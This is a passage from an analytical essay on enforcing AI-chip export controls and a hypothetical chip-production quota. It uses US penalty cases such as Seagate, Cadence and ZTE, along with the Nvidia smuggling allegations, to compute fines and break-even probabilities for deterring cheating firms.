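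The allegation relies largely on unnamed insiders, and former employees may have grievances against the people who ran the department. An earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, includes complaints from former officials about "chaos" and "micromanaging" as well as a failure to act on evidence. An investigator may also regard it as interference when a superior stops a case because it is weak or because scarce staff would be more useful elsewhere. Still, two news organisations have now reported that Commerce investigations stopped after senior officials became involved, and in the Megaspeed case the New York Times described a specific email. The claim deserves to be taken seriously, though nobody has yet proved that Lutnick or Kessler stopped a case to protect Nvidia.

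The chance of facing charges depends heavily on which side of this dispute is right, as a rough calculation shows. If "dozens" means 24 stalled investigations, the smallest number the word allows, and all of them concerned real violations and were separate from the six that led to charges, the government brought charges in one case out of five. With a detection rate of 23%, the overall chance of facing charges would be about 5%. If officials instead acted on 90% of what they found, it would be about 21%, close to the 25% chance of the maximum fine needed to deter a seller with a 50% profit margin. Both assumptions about the stalled cases are doubtful, because some probably involved no violation and others may have ended up among the six. But how often penalties are imposed is at least as uncertain as how often violations are detected, and estimates of the number of smuggled chips cannot reduce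 that uncertainty.

### What Nvidia admits and denies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on the day CBS published its report. He told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia has the best records of where its chips went, and it no longer disputes that some end up in China. Huang gave no number, so his admission does not narrow the estimates.

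In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

Huang's denial does not settle whether Nvidia broke the law, because BIS defines knowledge broadly. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators quoted BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding bad information, does not protect a company and can make its penalty worse. The question for Nvidia is therefore what its staff could see in Megaspeed's orders, as it is for TSMC with Sophgo's. Senator Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying about Nvidia's sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No agency has announced a finding that Nvidia broke export controls.

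Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and it has developed software to help detect smuggling. These steps could raise the chance of detection, since Nvidia's own count of chips at Megaspeed's sites exposed the gap. But Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Nvidia's standing with the White House may affect the chance of a penalty more than its compliance programme does. Huang briefly left his post in November 2026 as the scandal grew. He testified that President Trump called him twice while he was away, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. This suggests that an official considering a fine against Nvidia would have to expect attention from the top of the government, as BIS received when it banned ZTE, though it is not evidence that Trump or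 Vance interfered in an investigation.

Political pressure can now also push officials to enforce the rules. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, report that the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear. By 4 December, some Republican senators wanted to help Democrats remove him over his handling of the affair, according to Caputo and Kight (2026), in *GOP "hunger" to remove Lutnick rises in the Senate*. An official who drops a chip-smuggling case in 2027 may therefore face more personal risk than one who did so in 2025. If so, violators' chance of being punished could rise quickly without any change in the law or the number of investigators, and fall just as quickly once Congress loses interest.

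## What the cases imply for penalties under a chip-production quota

No quota on AI chips exists, so this example is invented. Suppose a firm secretly makes 100,000 more accelerators than its quota allows and sells them for $40,000 each. It spends $10,000 on each one, including $1,000 that it pays a foundry for the dies and their packaging. The firm makes a $3 billion profit on $4 billion of sales, while the foundry bills it only $100 million. The costs are assumptions, but the price is what the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives for an Nvidia H100.

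The table applies three penalty ratios from the US settlements to both sums.

| Penalty ratio | Fine on the foundry's invoices | Fine on final sales | Break-even probability, fine on final sales | Same, with the gain confiscated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (Seagate) | $27 million | $1.08 billion | None is high enough | 74% |
| 0.5 (Bosch) | $50 million | $2 billion | None is high enough | 60% |
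| 2 (Applied Materials) | $200 million | $8 billion | 37.5% | 27% |

Only the $8 billion fine exceeds the gain. At Seagate's ratio, a fine based on final sales would let the firm keep $1.92 billion of the gain, even if the firm were certain to be fined. If the fine were based on the foundry's invoices, the firm would keep at least $2.8 billion. The choice of base matters more than the choice of ratio, because switching from the invoices to final sales multiplies the fine by 40, while raising the ratio from Seagate's to the legal maximum multiplies it by about seven.

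### What scarcity does to the gain

A quota that limits supply will also raise the prices of both legal and illegal chips. The next table varies the selling price and keeps the cost at $10,000.

| Price per accelerator | Gain | Fine at twice final sales | Break-even probability | Gain divided by a $200 million fine on invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1 billion | $4 billion | 25% | 5 |
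| $40,000 | $3 billion | $8 billion | 37.5% | 15 |
| $50,000 | $4 billion | $10 billion | 40% | 20 |
| $100,000 | $9 billion | $20 billion | 45% | 45 |

A fine of twice the final sales rises with the price of accelerators, so the break-even probability stays below 50% however scarce they become. A fine of half the final sales covers the gain only if the price is $20,000 or less. A fine based on the foundry's invoices rises with scarcity only if the foundry raises its own prices.

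On a campaign page, the Center for AI Safety values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. A price of $100,000 per chip would therefore require a worse shortage than export controls seem to have caused in China. Such a price is possible under a global quota, because no country would have a plentiful legal supply. A fixed fine per chip that deters cheating in the first year may be too low a few years later, when the quota has made chips scarcer and more expensive.

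### The base of the fine

The US formula bases the maximum penalty on the value of the punished company's own sale, so a firm that exported the finished accelerators would already face a maximum based on $4 billion. The foundry's smaller sale becomes a problem as a base when the authorities can reach only the foundry, as may happen with the TSMC dies that ended up at Huawei.

Even then, a fine based on the invoices may be enough to deter the foundry. At TSMC's 2024 gross margin of 56%, the foundry would earn about $56 million on the order, so a $200 million fine would have a break-even probability of 28%. This holds only if the foundry is paid its normal price. If the seller secretly paid it another $5,000 per accelerator, its gain would rise to $556 million, and even a certain $200 million fine would not deter it.

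A quota could instead base the foundry's fine on the value of the finished accelerators. That would be reasonable for a foundry that joined in the scheme, but one deceived by a customer could face an $8 billion fine over a $56 million profit. It might then refuse every small or unfamiliar designer. The larger base makes more sense if the authorities must show that the foundry knew about the scheme, in BIS's broad sense of the word, and fines in other cases are based on the invoice.

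Some accelerators have no final selling price because a cloud company designs them for its own data centres or a military orders them for its own use. The agreement would need a substitute, such as the market price of a comparable chip, and the parties would do better to settle on one before anyone breaks the quota.

One way to find that price is to let firms trade their quotas. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar market, in which AI developers would obtain permits for the computing power they use in high-stakes training runs. If chipmakers could buy and sell the right to make one accelerator, the price of that right would settle near the profit on one more chip, which is $30,000 in the example. A fine of four times that price for each chip over the quota would total $12 billion, and the break-even probability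 would be 25% however scarce chips were. However, few firms design leading accelerators, so there might be little trading, and one large firm could influence the price.

The agreement could also penalize a firm by cutting its future quota. If a firm made 100,000 illegal accelerators and lost four units of quota for each, it would give up the profit on 400,000 chips, again $12 billion if prices stayed the same. Cancelling 100,000 of those units would bring total production back to the agreed level, and competitors could receive the other 300,000 to avoid a shortage for customers. The penalty would not deter a firm that planned to leave the business, or one whose government was about to leave the agreement.

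### Whether to keep a ceiling

A fine of twice the final sales may still be too small. Judging from the smuggling cases, a violator's overall chance of facing charges might be anywhere from 5% to 21%. At 21%, the fine in the example would have to be about $14 billion, or 3.6 times final sales. At 5%, it would have to be $60 billion, which is more than TSMC's net profit for 2025. The fourfold maximum Peters suggested to Congress would allow a fine of $16 billion, which has a break-even probability of 19%.

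Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* argues for sharply higher export-control penalties. It contrasts Cadence's $95 million fine with the almost $2 billion that TD Bank paid for weak anti-money-laundering controls. The TD Bank case shows that American authorities will impose penalties of that size on a large company for failing to police its customers, though they have not yet done so to a chipmaker.

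Removing the ceiling on fines increases deterrence only up to the amount the firm can pay. If everything the firm owns, including the illegal profit, is worth $5 billion, a $60 billion fine deters it no more than a $5 billion one, and the break-even probability cannot fall below 60%.

Better inspection would probably deter more violations than a higher maximum penalty. If inspectors caught 80% of secret production and governments punished 90% of the cases, the chance of punishment would be 72% and a fine of $4.2 billion would be enough to deter it. An 80% detection rate would be unrealistic for smuggling, but it is more plausible for production because advanced chips are made in very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, which leading accelerators need.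 They judge that nobody can currently build a secret plant able to make frontier AI chips.

Hiding extra output inside a known plant is easier. At 50 working accelerator dies per wafer, 100,000 accelerators with one die each need 2,000 wafers, or 0.016% of the wafers that TSMC shipped in 2024. Inspectors who only counted wafers would probably miss them. They would have to track individual chips and compare the foundry's records with those of the memory makers and packaging plants, so that a cheat would have to falsify records at several companies.

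### Taking back the gain and the chips

Confiscating the profit on top of the $8 billion fine would lower the break-even probability from 37.5% to 27%. The profit may be hard to measure, because the firm can move costs between subsidiaries. US criminal forfeiture avoids that problem by taking gross proceeds, which here are the full $4 billion. The firm would then lose $12 billion including the fine, and the break-even probability would be 25%.

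However, no payment takes the 100,000 accelerators out of use, and a quota is meant to limit how many are in use. The agreement would also have to let governments seize illegal chips from whoever has them. The risk of seizure would weaken the incentive to make them as well. If buyers thought they had a 30% chance of losing the chips, they might pay $28,000 each instead of $40,000. The firm's gain would fall from $3 billion to $1.8 billion, and even with a fine tied to the lower price, the break-even probability would fall to 32%. For the price to fall, buyers would have to know that the chips were illegal, which they could check if every lawful accelerator had a registered serial number.

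### Deposits, bans and smaller steps

Delay would weaken even the $8 billion fine. If the firm paid five years after the violation and discounted future money at 10% a year, the fine would cost it the equivalent of $5 billion, and the break-even probability would be 60%. A deposit in escrow, like the one ZTE made in 2018, can offset part of this effect if the firm also forfeits the interest. At 5% interest, the break-even probability would fall to 47%.

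A deposit would also save the authorities from having to collect a fine from a company in an uncooperative country. Tying up $8 billion would cost the firm $400 million a year if it could earn 5% elsewhere. The firm may be able to afford this. If its legal quota were one million accelerators and it earned $30,000 on each, its lawful profit would be $30 billion a year, and the deposit would cost it 1.3% of that.

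A suspended ban is more credible under a quota than under export controls, because it can be much narrower than the one that halted ZTE. A quota authority could bar a designer from having accelerators made but leave the rest of its business alone, while competitors took over its quota and used the same foundry. An 89-day ban, as long as ZTE's, would cost the firm with the million-unit quota about $7.3 billion in lost profit. If the ban were the only penalty, the break-even probability would be 41%.

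That solution does not work if the foundry breaking the quota is as hard to replace as TSMC. The credible penalties are then probably fines, permanent inspectors in the plant and dismissal of the managers responsible.

The authorities also need penalties small enough for lesser offences, as ZTE's false letters about bonuses showed. The table gives one possible series of steps for a quota.

| Breach | Response | Closest US precedent |
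|---|---|---|
| Late or inaccurate report, no extra chips | A small part of the deposit | ZTE's escrow terms of 2018 |
| Accidental overproduction that the firm reports | An equal cut in next year's quota | Bosch and Exyte, which paid about half their sales |
| Accidental overproduction that inspectors find | The same cut and a fine above the profit | Seagate, though its fine may have been below its profit |
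| Secret production | Loss of the gain and the chips, and a fine of several times the gain | Cadence and ZTE's 2017 settlement |
| A second secret run, or false records | The suspended ban takes effect | ZTE's 2018 ban |

The response to an accidental excess is deliberately milder than BIS's treatment of Bosch. A firm that reports its own mistake has given up the advantage it gained, and also fining it would give other firms a reason not to report theirs.

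### Penalties in the proposed agreements

Published proposals for limiting AI chips contain far more about monitoring factories than about penalizing the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, six of which would track chip production and two of which would cap it. They left penalties out of the comparison, treating them as a matter for the institution that runs the agreement.

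One of the two proposals with a cap is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its executive council could limit the world's annual production of AI chips, to stop countries building up a stock they could use after leaving the treaty. Production would halt at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. Each country would have to punish organisations for restricted research, which includes designing more efficient AI chips, with penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and large enough to deter. But the article on chip production contains no such duty, so the treaty leaves open what would happen to a firm that made too many chips.

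The draft treaty's other sanctions apply to countries. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for economic sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can go as far as cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. Surrendering the hardware would suit the invented case because it would take the chips out of use, but none of these measures targets the firm's $3 billion.

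The draft's timetable is also much faster than US enforcement has been. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In the large chip-sector settlements, BIS imposed penalties between 2.7 and about ten years after the first violation. A council could perhaps order a plant to stop within days, but a multibillion-dollar fine would take longer if the firm had a right to contest it.

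The other proposal with a cap, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would make chip plants register with an international body, report how much they produce and accept surprise audits. It suggests that regional coalitions could help by "aligning penalties", but its plan for the registry doesn't say how large the penalties would be. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists factory inspections as a way to verify a limit on the number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. These methods would make violations more likely to be discovered, but they don't include penalties.

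A draft on limiting the computing power used in AI development, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is no more specific. Each country would take "appropriate measures" to enforce it.

The most detailed recent plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the version described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments put auditors in chip factories and tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers. Astral Codex Ten's other post on the plan compares these rules to those for makers of addictive medicines, who must register and accept inspections. That post's list of chip rules includes no penalty for a factory that breaks them.

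In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, proposed that national governments regulate their own companies and check on one another, instead of setting up a world regulator. Penalties would then depend on national law, as they would under the draft treaty, whose commentary cites the American statutes implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone. If American legislators modelled a quota law on the 2018 Act, they might well copy its maximum penalty of twice the transaction value. They would then have to define the transaction value of a chip made in breach of the quota.

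The proposals don't discuss fines because they concentrate on whether rival governments could verify an agreement. But the US record suggests that verification may not be the hardest part. BIS knew what Seagate was selling and to whom, yet the fine was probably less than Seagate's gain.

### How far export controls resemble a quota

The accelerators smuggled to China would have been legal in Texas, and Seagate could have sold some of its drives to other customers. An accelerator made above the quota is illegal everywhere, so the company gives up no lawful sale by selling it, and the whole $3 billion counts as gain. Other things being equal, this makes breaking a quota more profitable than breaking export controls.

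Breaches of a quota could also be easier to detect than breaches of export controls. A diverted chip looks the same as a lawful one, so investigators have to trace its route. With a complete register, a single accelerator found anywhere without a valid serial number would show that somebody had broken the quota. A firm would still weigh its gain against the chance and size of the penalty, so the US cases remain useful evidence of governments' willingness to punish, but they are much less useful as evidence about detection.

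A more serious objection is that BIS's penalties rest on American power. ZTE paid because it could not operate without American parts, and companies settle with BIS because they want to keep their access to American technology. An international body enforcing a quota would have no technology or market access to withhold.

The treaty's members would together control more of the supply chain than the United States does alone. The only maker of the most advanced lithography machines is Dutch, and two of the three high-bandwidth memory makers are South Korean. Under the draft treaty, transferring chipmaking equipment even between members requires consensus on the executive council, so a member that protected a cheating firm could have its factories cut off from that equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would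 deny the most advanced chips to countries outside it.

Such leverage is strongest against countries that depend on imports. China has its own foundries and accelerator designers, but the House Select Committee on the CCP says it still depends on foreign chipmaking equipment and that Washington has not fully used this dependency. The threat of a cutoff would probably be larger than BIS's but harder to carry out, because the supplying countries would lose sales, as happened with the ZTE ban, and several governments would have to accept that loss at once.

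Some of the US cases, such as Bosch's and Exyte's, involved no plan to break the law. Those settlements are poor guides to the punishment for a firm that secretly makes 100,000 accelerators, because that firm would be breaking the quota deliberately. The Cadence case and the 2017 ZTE case are better guides. Cadence paid 3.1 times the value of its illegal sales, and ZTE paid roughly 1.8 times.

Accidents would still happen under a quota, and one kind is specific to chipmaking. A foundry cannot know in advance exactly how many dies on a wafer will work. Suppose a firm with a quota of one million working dies orders 20,000 wafers, expecting 50 working dies from each. If manufacturing improves and each wafer yields 55, the firm will exceed its quota by 100,000. A sensible rule would let it store the excess under seal and count it towards the next year's quota. The rule would also have to stop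 firms from deliberately underestimating their yields and secretly selling the excess.

The export-control cases are least useful as a guide when a government wants its own firm to break the quota. In all of them, the US government was punishing companies for conduct it opposed. A country hoping to lead in AI might value 100,000 extra accelerators at much more than $3 billion, and it could refund any fine it had to impose. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators may lack the independence to enforce even national law consistently. It points to the country's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies, as a partial answer.

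Inspection alone may not be enough. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that somebody has to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a covert project. A government protecting its firm would call it an accounting error. The agreement could limit that discretion by letting an outside body determine the number of illegal chips. The firm would then forfeit a fixed part of the deposit unless a majority of members voted to prevent it. The deposit would have to be held in a bank outside the firm's home country.

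If a government is determined to cheat, the penalty has to make the country lose something. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview, describes one method, which is to build new data centres in third countries where the rival could destroy them if the deal collapsed. That is far too drastic a response to 100,000 excess chips. A milder response would let the other side make 100,000 extra chips too, which would cancel the advantage without a finding of bad faith. It would also raise the world's total number of chips, so it would protect the balance between rivals but weaken the limit itself.
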